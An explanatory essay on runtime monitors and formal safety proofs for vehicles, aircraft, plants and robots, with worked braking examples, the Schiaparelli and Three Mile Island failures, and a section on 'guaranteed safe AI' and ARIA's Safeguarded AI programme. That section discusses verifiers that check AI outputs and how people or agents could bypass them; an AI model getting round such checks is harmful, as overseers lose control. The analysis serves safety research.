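Early, gentle corrections suit a passenger car, but fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so the US Air Force needed a system that would intervene only at the last moment. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in use on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014, is a Simplex system in which the pilot is the unverified controller.

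The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its recovery manoeuvre now. It uses GPS and a digital terrain database to compare this path with the terrain, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. If the path meets the terrain or a buffer above it, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the designers chose a single familiar manoeuvre over an optimised one partly because pilots trust what they understand.

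The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system must not pull up during landing or mid-air refuelling. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. In 1995, researchers studied how late the system could act by having pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on those tests, the designers accept a recovery as nuisance-free if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

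In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

Air Combat Command counts a save that month as the fourth by the automatic ground collision avoidance system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The F-35 has had the system since 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians servicing F-16 components in March 2026.

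These saves are strong evidence that the system works, but they do not prove it. The same is true of the tests before deployment, in which Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If one recovery in 560 failed at random, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing 1,670 successes in a row. The Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Some gaps are deliberate, since the system does not act when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

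Auto GCAS ends its manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. It does not try to bring the aircraft to a lasting safe state. If the pilot is still unconscious and the aircraft dives again, its safety depends on the system activating a second time.

### Delaying and inserting commands

*Runtime enforcement* also changes the timing of commands, whereas the systems described so far decide what to do with a command when it arrives. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) describe an enforcer that can suppress a command, delay it, or insert one that the controller never gave. The specification is a hybrid automaton that defines the permitted states in each driving mode, and the enforcer uses it to predict when the system will leave those states.

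Their example is a car with a faulty cruise control, 95 m behind another car that travels at a constant 50 km/h. The gap must stay above 10 m. Without the enforcer, the faulty commands eventually break this rule. With it, the first 11 seconds go as follows:

| Time | Command from the controller | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Accelerate | Delays it to 1.29 s, when the gap reaches 100 m |
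| 2 s and 3 s | Accelerate | Lets both through |
| 5.22 s | None | Inserts "hold speed" as the gap falls below 100 m |
| 6 s | Hold speed | Lets it through |
| 9 s | Accelerate | Suppresses it, because the gap is only 79 m |
| 10.67 s | None | Inserts "slow down" as the gap falls below 70 m |

The inserted commands matter because the controller issues only one command per second. A monitor that checked commands only on arrival could not have reacted until 6 seconds and 11 seconds. The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per command on an ordinary laptop processor, measured in a single simulated drive of 15 seconds. Because the enforcer has to solve reachability problems during the drive, the method works only for classes of automata for which an algorithm can solve them.

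Sarwar and colleagues also give a condition for an enforcer to exist, which is that in every permitted state some command leads to another permitted state. As written, this is too weak, because "continue as before" counts as a command and is always available, so every specification meets the condition. Even without that command, the condition covers only the next step, so it accepts states from which a violation is already inevitable. The permitted states must therefore account for braking distance from the start, which means the designer still has to find an invariant set. In their example, Sarwar and colleagues do this by setting the limits for each mode from a curve of maximum speed against distance.

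### Checking the rest of the journey

A planner can avoid every collision and still skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up the fuel that the vehicle needs to finish its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) addresses these failures with a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the vehicle would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission.

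Tests of the mission monitor used a driving simulator and deliberately faulty plans, with 108 simulated drives for each method. With no monitor, 44% of missions succeeded. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety also reached 44% and detected none of the faulty plans. The mission monitor raised the rate to 73% and reduced the share of drives that entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%. Success rose from 52% when the monitor looked one step ahead to 72% when it looked four steps ahead, but eight steps added only one more percentage point. In separate drives without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands.

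Tsai and Hariri attribute the remaining failures mainly to the fallback rather than the monitor. The fallback took over in all 30 failed missions but could not save them, although in 9 the monitor also detected the problem late or not at all. More seriously, 24 of the 30 involved a failure of basic driving safety. The fallback slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane, but Tsai and Hariri do not prove that this is safe from every state in which the monitor may hand over control.

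## What is left of the proof when the physical model is wrong?

A runtime monitor can detect that the brakes are weaker than the model allows, but by then the vehicle may no longer have room to stop. If rain has reduced the available deceleration from 5 m/s² to 3 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s needs 400/6, or about 66.7 m, to stop. A controller that still calculates with 5 m/s² may wait until the gap is 40 m before it brakes, and the vehicle then hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s (46 km/h).

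The theorem is still true, but it guarantees a stop only if the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the gap is at least 40 m. On the wet road the brakes deliver less, so the theorem no longer applies. Leaving the deceleration as a symbol b does not solve the problem, because the controller still needs a number for b, and the 5 it uses is wrong on this road. With the correct value, b = 3, the starting condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) becomes 400 ≤ 240, which is false, so the general theorem correctly gives no guarantee.

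Engineers can make the conditions easier to satisfy, so that the theorem applies on more roads. Doing so always costs something.

### Proving the claim for a range of roads

If the deceleration never falls below some minimum b_min, engineers can use b_min in the stopping condition:

v² ≤ 2 b_min (m − x).

The proof hardly changes. The gap still shrinks at the rate v. The calculated stopping distance v²/(2b_min) shrinks at the rate vb/b_min, where b is the deceleration at that moment, and this is at least v because b is at least b_min. So the margin never shrinks, even if the grip changes from one metre to the next. (A separate proof for each constant deceleration between 3 and 5 m/s² would not automatically cover a road with wet and dry patches.)

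The price is a more cautious vehicle:

| Assumed minimum deceleration | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 22.4 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | 17.3 m/s |
| 1 m/s², as on ice | 200 m | 10 m/s |

A vehicle designed to allow for ice all year has to drive slowly even on dry roads in July. The minimum friction used in the proof could instead vary with the weather, but the proof would then depend on the vehicle's rain and temperature sensors.

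Strong braking can be the worst case when another car is following. A car that follows at 20 m/s, reacts after one second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 70 m to stop. If the front car stops in 40 m, a gap of 30 m is enough. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m and the gap must be 45 m. A proof about both cars therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit on the front car's deceleration.

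### Actuators that follow commands only roughly

A range for the road does not cover an actuator that responds inaccurately to every command, including commands to accelerate. Mitsch and Platzer describe such errors with a standard pattern, the *Δ-disturbance normal form*. In the notation used for the braking proof, with x now standing for the whole state, it is

`u := *; ?ctrl(u); w := *; ?(u − Δ ≤ w ≤ u + Δ); {x' = f(x, w)}`

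The controller picks a command u that its rules allow, but the plant receives some value w within Δ of u. Mitsch and Platzer give wheel slip as an example of what can cause the difference. The value w stays constant during one control cycle but can change in the next, and the proof has to cover every value within Δ of the command.

With Δ = 1 m/s², a command to brake at 5 m/s² may produce only 4, which lengthens the stop as much as the forward push of 1 m/s² did in Fulton and Platzer's model. A command to accelerate at 2 m/s² may produce 3. The gap the vehicle needs to accelerate safely for one more 0.1-second cycle is now about 53.5 m, compared with 42.8 m when the actuator is exact.

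The vehicle has no instrument that measures w, so a monitor checks whether *some* value within Δ of the command would explain the measured change in speed. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the speed should have fallen by between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s. A fall of 0.45 m/s passes, because a deceleration of 4.5 m/s² would explain it, but a fall of 0.3 m/s fails. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the invariant was true before the cycle and the measurements pass, it is still true afterwards, as long as the invariant does not contain w.

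The extra logic adds little computation at runtime. For a train controller, the monitor grew from 74 to 109 operators, and its derivation grew from 1,309 to 3,703 proof steps. The larger drawback is that it makes the vehicle more cautious. If a patch of ice reduces the deceleration by 2.5 m/s² when Δ is 1, the theorem no longer applies to the vehicle.

### Testing whether the plant fits the model

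Engineers can estimate b_min and Δ by testing the plant. In *conformance testing*, they send the same commands to the plant and the model and check whether the model can reproduce what the plant did. Safety requires the model to allow every motion the plant can make, though it may also allow motions the plant never makes.

The conformance test is stricter than watching whether the vehicle stops in time. Suppose the vehicle brakes at only 4.2 m/s² with an obstacle 50 m away. It stops after 47.6 m, so a test driver may well record a success. But the original model predicted a stop after 40 m, so the conformance test fails, and engineers learn that the proof's model does not describe this vehicle. They can then widen the model's range of decelerations and repeat the proof.

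Test results that match the model cannot confirm it, however many there are, though a single mismatch refutes it. Fifty stops from 10 m/s on a cool morning do not show how the brakes will perform after overheating on a mountain road. Circumstances can also change after the tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. This suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but the estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to autonomous vehicles and become more aggressive around them.

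### Guarantees learned from data

Some methods aim to draw mathematically justified conclusions about untested cases from a limited number of measurements. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a few hundred articles on them. *Indirect* methods first learn a model and then verify it, so a wrong model can still invalidate the result. According to the survey, the mismatch between the learned model and the real system remains difficult to quantify, and the approach works mainly for linear systems and some classes of nonlinear ones. *Direct* methods derive a guarantee from the data without building a model, but they still need assumptions, which determine whether the guarantee is deterministic or probabilistic.

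One kind of deterministic guarantee relies on *Lipschitz continuity*, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Suppose engineers know that the stopping distance changes by at most 6 m for each 1 m/s change in initial speed. They test the vehicle at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 m/s, and it stops after 44.1 m at 21 m/s and 48.4 m at 22 m/s. Between those two speeds, the stopping distance can exceed either measurement by at most 6 m for each 1 m/s of difference in speed. The lower of these two limits is never more than about 49.3 m. The five tests therefore prove that the vehicle stops within 50 m from every speed between 18 and 22 m/s.

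If the engineers had tested only 18, 20 and 22 m/s, the limit would have been 50.2 m and the proof would have failed, although the vehicle is the same. The samples have to be close enough together across the whole range, and the number of tests grows quickly as more quantities vary. Covering every combination of five values for each of five quantities, such as speed, load, slope, temperature and tyre wear, takes 3,125 tests. The 6 m figure is also an assumption. If engineers estimate it from the same tests, they can be no more certain of the conclusion than of the estimate.

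Another deterministic method relies on known structure in the system. If the stopping distance never decreases when the speed or the load rises, one test at the highest speed and load gives an upper limit for all lower speeds and loads on the same road. In a linear system, a few noise-free measurements determine every coefficient if they are varied enough.

Statistical guarantees don't require knowledge of how the system behaves between samples. The survey groups them under *probably approximately correct* (PAC) and *scenario-based* methods. In a simple version, engineers make 300 emergency stops and take the weakest deceleration they observe, say 4.2 m/s², as their lower limit. If more than 1% of all stops were weaker than this limit, all 300 tests must have missed the weakest 1%, which has a probability of at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence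 that at most 1% of stops have a deceleration below 4.2 m/s².

The 95% confidence level leaves a 5% chance that the sample was unrepresentative, while the 1% is how often the limit may fail even if the sample was representative. One failure in a hundred is poor for an emergency brake. To show that the rate is at most one in a million with the same confidence, the engineers would need about 3 million stops.

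The calculation also assumes that the test stops are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as future stops. Three hundred stops on one dry afternoon meet neither condition for a vehicle that will drive through the winter. The Lipschitz method requires neither condition, so engineers can place the samples wherever they like, but they have to know a limit on the rate of change.

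A newer indirect method trains a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the results of an action. Its average accuracy is weak evidence of safety. A model that predicts 99 stopping distances perfectly and is wrong by 50 m on the hundredth has an average error of only half a metre. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, partly because observation, planning and execution can also introduce errors. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a model's prediction can be plausible but too imprecise for a safe decision.

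### Equipment that may already have failed

All these ranges describe working brakes. A proof about a chemical plant's shut-off valve similarly assumes that the valve will close on command. Because such a valve may stand open for months, it can seize without anyone noticing.

Reliability engineers measure this risk as the *average probability of failure on demand*. Let λ be the rate of hidden failures and T the time between tests. If the valve worked at the last test, the probability that it has failed after a time t is about λt, as long as this is small. It rises steadily from zero just after a test to λT just before the next, so the average is about

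λT/2.

With a failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the average probability that the valve is already broken when an emergency occurs is about 0.0044, or roughly 1 in 228. The day before the test, the probability is about twice that.

This test is called a *proof test*, which is unrelated to mathematical proof. Technicians make the equipment do its job, for example by closing the valve completely, and repair it if it fails. After a successful test, the operators know that the valve works today, so the probability of a hidden failure returns to nearly zero, although the valve is no more durable than before. Testing every six months instead of every year halves the average probability to 0.0022.

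That holds only if the test reveals every kind of failure. Suppose it misses a tenth of failures, perhaps because technicians close the valve with no pressure in the pipe. Those failures accumulate until someone replaces the valve. Over a ten-year life, the average probability of failure rises from 0.0044 to about 0.0083.

A second valve in series makes failure much less likely. Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual rule that if two redundant parts fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Squaring 0.0044 gives about one failure in 52,000 demands. If technicians test both valves on the same day, the true average is about one in 39,000, because both valves reach their riskiest period together. Shared causes raise the failure rate much more. If 5% of failures disable both valves at once, for instance through a bad batch of grease, those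 failures alone occur in about one demand in 4,600.

A safety claim about the real plant should therefore include both the mathematical proof and the failure rate. If the proof shows that a working valve always prevents an overflow, and the valve works on 99.56% of demands, the strongest possible claim for the real plant is that the valve prevents an overflow on 99.56% of demands.

### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

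Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to provide guarantees of this kind. In their proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the model. For the braking vehicle, the world model would be the equations of motion with a range of decelerations, the specification would be the requirement to stop short of the obstacle, and the verifier would be a theorem prover. The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

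"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data. Level 2 uses machine-learned causal models that people can test, and at level 3 experts audit the models fully. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. Level 5 needs no model because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The paper's expectation that hand-written models will reach level 4 or 5 seems generous for the braking vehicle, because nobody derived its range of decelerations from the laws of physics.

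Critics object that proofs are about symbols, and that no car or drone comes with a proof that it will not hurt anyone. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into studying the threats directly.

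Defenders reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. A proof that covers every deceleration of 3 m/s² or more holds on any road that provides at least that much. This argument works better for brakes than for people, whose behaviour Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling as a set of possibilities. A pedestrian standing 2 m from the vehicle's path could run into it at 3 m/s, which takes two thirds of a second. To be sure of stopping in that time, a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² could drive past anyone on the pavement at no more than 3.3 m/s, or 12 km/h. The model would be sound, but few people would buy a car with that restriction. The disagreement is largely about whether, in the settings that matter, a model can cover how people and things actually behave and still let the system do something useful.

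Another reply is that everyday physics is known well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that a specification can forbid a system from leaving them. They acknowledge that the computation would be immense. Even if they are right about the theories, the vehicle on the wet road crashed because of the water, not because of a gap in the laws of mechanics. Engineers measure tyre grip because no one can calculate it from the equations for quarks and electrons. Defenders point out that limits on the unknown quantities can replace exact values, but those limits also come from measurements.

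Dalrymple and colleagues also address the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their first answer is to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and ten decisions a second, this lower bound is 96.5% for one hour of driving. Raising it to 99.99% would require an ε of about 3 in a billion. The formula is sound, but engineers have to establish ε separately. To establish a value that low by sampling, they would need roughly a billion steps without a model error, or 30,000 hours of driving, under the same independence assumptions as before.

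Their next answer is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone carrying out a plan needs only one course of action that works and can correct mistakes along the way, as a driver can steer without a theory of tyres, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every course of action the system might take. The system's own predictions may also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can audit.

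Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A runtime monitor can check explicit assumptions, as ModelPlex does. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that this only moves the problem is fair, but the problem is now in explicit assumptions that people can inspect.

DNA synthesis machines have become a test case for safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology to verify that a DNA sequence is safe for humans. Defenders respond that they meant a narrower requirement, that the machine can produce only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Proving this looks feasible, but the guarantee would then depend on the board's judgment of which sequences are safe.

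Hatfield-Dodds also considers large neural networks far too big for formal verification. The proposal does not require verifying them, because the verifier can check each output instead, as in a Simplex system. Some advocates would use AI only to build verified tools, and the objection to this is harder to answer. Anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer, and no proof protects against people who choose not to use the verifier.

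### What the British programme has delivered

The largest practical test of these ideas was supposed to come from the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) aimed to show that AI could outperform existing operations in fields such as electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks while meeting quantitative safety guarantees.

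ARIA has since narrowed the plan twice. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025) explains that ARIA cancelled its search for a team to develop specialised machine learning because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the second phase of its applications in physical systems and let the first-phase projects finish, according to the programme's overview page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The revised plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof and puts cybersecurity first. Physical systems are to follow as the tools mature, but the programme ends in late 2027.

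The results ARIA had published by late 2026 are mostly foundational. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven of the theory projects as closed and others as still active. Together, these projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. According to the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA was inviting teams in December 2026 to build security software with machine-checked proofs. None of these accounts describes a physical system operating under a quantitative guarantee.

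ARIA stopped the physical demonstrations before they could succeed or fail. Its stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and, according to Ammann, the declining chance of timely international agreement on checking powerful AI systems in this way. The second reason resembles the objection about people who bypass the verifier. The move towards software also fits the critics' view of where proof works best, because a program's instructions are available in full and have no physical properties, such as friction, that someone must measure.

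### Limits built into the hardware

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. Young also reports ongoing work to prove that even simplified versions of the problem a system faces in checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently, although many practical cases are easy. Because of these difficulties, Young proposes enforcing safety limits physically, so that they hold whatever state the software is in.

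For a vehicle, one such limit is a motor and gearbox that cannot drive it faster than 5 m/s on level ground. Faulty or malicious software could still drive the vehicle into the obstacle, but with only a sixteenth of the energy of a collision at 20 m/s. The claim requires no definition of harm and no analysis of the program. It also doesn't depend on the road surface, because a slippery road may increase the stopping distance but cannot make the motor turn faster.

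A vehicle physically limited to 5 m/s could never use a motorway. Proving that the limit holds also requires a physical model. On a steep hill, gravity can push the vehicle past 5 m/s if the clutch slips or a gear breaks. Engineers would have to include the slope in the proof and test the gearbox for hidden damage, just as they test the valve.

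## What can sensor data establish about the state actually reached?

In March 1979, a relief valve on a reactor's cooling system at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed but failed to close. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

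The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only whether the controls had sent a signal to close the valve. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but it could not show whether the valve was stuck. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since required "direct indication" of the valve's position, and its *References and Guidance* lists this requirement among the current rules.

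### A lander that calculated a negative altitude

At Three Mile Island, the light did not depend on the valve's position at all. The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander had working sensors and still crashed on Mars in October 2016. Tolker-Nielsen's *ExoMars 2016* (2017), the report of the agency's inquiry, gives the sequence:

1. When the parachute opened, the lander swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached the top of its range and raised a "saturated" flag.
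2. The flag stayed up for too long. While it was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning at the maximum rate, although it was really swinging back and forth. The estimated orientation ended up wrong by about 165°, almost upside down.
3. A radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km becomes an altitude of −3.6 km.
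4. A consistency check between the radar and the estimated motion failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because landing was impossible without it, and kept the wrong orientation.
5. Because the calculated altitude was negative, the software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and switched them off.

According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the Schiaparelli lander was still about 3.7 km up when it activated its ground systems as if it had landed. It hit the surface 34 seconds later at about 150 m/s.

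The engineers had believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds. At an assumed rate of 165° per second, that would add an error of about 2.5°, while a full second adds 165°. Tolker-Nielsen thinks the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter duration.

The lander's own data were enough to show that its orientation estimate was wrong. If the lander had been upside down, as estimated, its radar would have pointed at the sky and could not have received echoes from the ground, as it did. The inquiry recommended simple checks, such as that the altitude cannot be negative and cannot fall from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. Such checks catch only gross errors. If the estimated orientation had been wrong by 30°, the calculated altitude would have been about 3.2 km, which is plausible.

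### Braking on measured values

Until now, the braking vehicle's controller has used the true speed and distance. Suppose its sensors are accurate to within 0.5 m/s for speed and 1 m for distance. If they read 20 m/s and 40 m, the true speed could be 20.5 m/s and the true gap 39 m. The stopping distance from 20 m/s is 40 m, so a controller that relies on these readings and starts braking at that point could hit the obstacle at 5.5 m/s.

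To be safe, the controller must assume the worst values that fit the readings. With v̂ for the measured speed and d̂ for the measured distance, the stopping condition becomes

d̂ − 1 ≥ (v̂ + 0.5)²/(2b).

At a measured 20 m/s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the vehicle needs a measured gap of about 43 m (42.0 m + 1 m). The allowance for speed error grows with speed. At a measured 30 m/s, the vehicle needs about 94 m, compared with 90 m if the sensors were perfect.

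This margin is enough for a single decision to brake. A controller that decides ten times a second has a further problem, because the errors can change direction between readings. Suppose the true values are 20 m/s and 43.5 m, and the first readings are exact, so the condition holds. The next readings may be 1 m too low for distance and 0.5 m/s too high for speed. The condition then fails, even though the vehicle has behaved correctly.

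Mitsch and Platzer handle this with a controller proven safe before deployment and a monitor that runs during operation. Engineers prove that the controller is safe for *every* true value that fits the current reading, and that its commands ensure the same will hold at the next reading for any sensor error within the limits. The monitor applies the same kind of test as for inaccurate actuators, checking whether *some* true values within the error limits could have produced the last two readings. If the controller has the proven property and the readings pass this test, the true state is still in the invariant set.

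### Small errors that add up

A monitor that compares only successive readings can miss a slow drift. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if a sensor's error is at most Δ, then after n accepted steps the true value may differ from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1). With Δ = 0.5 m/s, the difference can reach 10 m/s after nine steps, which take less than a second of driving.

The remedy is to remember what earlier readings have already ruled out. Suppose a vehicle is supposed to be travelling at a constant speed, and its speed readings creep upwards:

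| Reading | True speeds that fit this reading | True speeds that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0 m/s | 19.5–20.5 m/s | 19.5–20.5 m/s |
| 20.4 m/s | 19.9–20.9 m/s | 19.9–20.5 m/s |
| 20.8 m/s | 20.3–21.3 m/s | 20.3–20.5 m/s |
| 21.2 m/s | 20.7–21.7 m/s | None |

Two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 1 m/s, so a monitor that compares neighbouring readings accepts all four. A monitor that tracks the limits in the last column raises an alarm at the fourth reading. It needs to store only the current lower and upper limits, which it shifts by the predicted change whenever the vehicle is meant to speed up or slow down. The alarm does not identify the cause, which could be that the vehicle is speeding up or that the sensor is less accurate than its specification.

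The stored limits can also let the controller use a smaller safety margin, because the range of possible true speeds can only shrink or stay the same when the readings are consistent. In the table, the range narrows from 1 m/s to 0.2 m/s in three readings.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated monitors that allow for sensor error. For a train controller, the monitor accepted 98% of the steps that fitted the model and none that didn't. For a water tank, 6% of the steps the monitor accepted did not fit the model. The train monitor has 206 operators, nearly twice as many as the version that allows for actuator errors.

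All of these guarantees assume that a sensor's error never exceeds its stated limit. A similar assumption failed when Schiaparelli's rotation sensor saturated, because the true rate could then have been any amount above the sensor's maximum. Mitsch and Platzer leave detecting faulty sensors to other software, which compares several sensors.

### When no sensor measures the quantity

Some quantities have no sensor, so software has to infer them from their effects on other readings. A vehicle without a speed sensor, for example, can work out its speed from two readings of its distance to an obstacle. If each reading is accurate to within 1 m, the distance travelled between them is accurate to within 2 m. At 20 m/s, readings taken a tenth of a second apart give a speed anywhere from 0 to 40 m/s, and readings taken one second apart give 18 to 22 m/s. Matching the 0.5 m/s accuracy of the missing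 sensor takes four seconds. The vehicle travels 80 m in that time and may hit the obstacle before the software knows the speed accurately enough.

A humanoid robot has the same problem with its *tilt*, the direction of gravity relative to its body, which it needs to know to stay upright. An accelerometer shows this direction when the robot stands still. When the robot moves, the accelerometer measures gravity and the robot's acceleration together. A forward acceleration of 1 m/s² shifts the apparent vertical by about 6°. A gyroscope measures how fast the robot is turning, and software can add up its readings to track the tilt, but any error in the starting value remains.

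### A machine-checked proof about tilt

An *estimator* is a program that combines sensor readings into one estimate of the state. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues, September 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a tilt estimator for humanoid robots. The estimator combines accelerometer and gyroscope readings with a measurement of the robot's velocity, which helps to separate gravity from the robot's own acceleration.

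The estimator works in two stages. The first produces a rough estimate, whose error z₁ obeys

z₁' = −α₁z₁,

where α₁ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. This error shrinks exponentially. The second stage turns the final estimate towards the rough one. Once the rough estimate is correct, the angle θ between the estimated and the true vertical obeys

θ' = −γ sin θ,

where γ is another positive constant. The angle shrinks whenever it is between 0° and 180°. With γ = 1 per second, an error of 10° falls to 1° in about 2.3 seconds. From 179°, the same correction takes about 9.5 seconds, because the sine is tiny near 180°. At exactly 180° the sine is zero, so the estimate stays upside down forever.

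The full proof has to cover both errors at once. It uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that never increases as the system runs:

V = |z₁|²/(2α₁) + |z₂|²/(2γ),

where z₂ is the error of the final estimate. Since V cannot increase, the errors stay within a bounded region. A theorem known as LaSalle's invariance principle then shows that they approach the states in which V stops falling. Only two such states exist, the correct estimate and the upside-down one. The errors change continuously, so they cannot keep jumping between the two, and they must settle at one of them.

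Affeldt and colleagues also prove that an estimate that starts close enough to the truth stays close to it. They have not yet proved in Rocq that almost every starting error leads to the correct estimate, or that the designer can make the estimate converge as fast as desired. An earlier paper by the estimator's designers proves both by conventional mathematics. Until those proofs are also checked in Rocq, the machine-checked theorem alone does not rule out a robot's estimate settling upside down, the mistake that destroyed Schiaparelli.

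The theorem also rests on assumptions about the sensors:

- All three measurements are exact, with no noise, no constant offset and no upper limit.
- The estimator updates continuously, whereas a computer updates in steps.
- The robot can measure its velocity. *Lyapunov-Stable Orientation Estimator for Humanoid Robots* (2020) describes how such a robot can approximate it from the position of an anchor point. If the anchor is a foot on the floor and the foot slips unnoticed, the velocity will be wrong.

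The result is therefore about the estimator's equations, and the program that implements them would need a separate proof. The result also doesn't limit how long the estimate takes to become accurate. A robot that loses its balance hits the floor in about a second, so an estimate that becomes accurate after ten seconds is too late.

### When two states look the same

The tilt estimator works because tilt affects the readings, but road grip does not affect a vehicle's speed or distance readings while it drives at a steady 20 m/s. Suppose the vehicle can decelerate at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a damp one, so it needs 40 m to stop on the dry road and 50 m on the damp one. If an obstacle is 51 m away, driving on for a tenth of a second reduces the gap to 49 m. The vehicle can then still stop in time on the dry road, but it will hit the obstacle on the damp one.

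A theorem by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, published in September 2026, limits what any monitor can do in such a situation. Their monitor is a gate that approves or rejects proposed actions, with a verified fallback behind it as in a Simplex system. The theorem concerns two possible states and one action, here "drive on", that is safe in the first state and unsafe in the second. It uses three quantities:

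- **ᾱ** is the risk, an upper limit on the probability that the gate approves any unsafe action in the second state.
- **β** is the loss of usefulness. In the first state, the gate approves the safe action with probability at least 1 − β.
- **δ** measures how well the gate can tell the two states apart. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to the same observation or set of observations. It is 0 if the states look identical and 1 if the gate can always distinguish them.

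The theorem states that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

On the damp road, the gate approves "drive on" with probability at most ᾱ. The gate's decision depends only on what it observes, so moving to the dry road can raise this probability by at most δ, to at most ᾱ + δ. On the dry road, the probability has to be at least 1 − β, so ᾱ + δ ≥ 1 − β.

Suppose δ = 0.1 and the engineers accept a risk of 0.01. Then β is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.89, so on dry roads the gate approves the safe action at most 11% of the time, and the vehicle brakes unnecessarily at least 89% of the time. For the gate to approve the action 90% of the time on dry roads, the engineers would have to accept a risk of at least 80% on damp ones.

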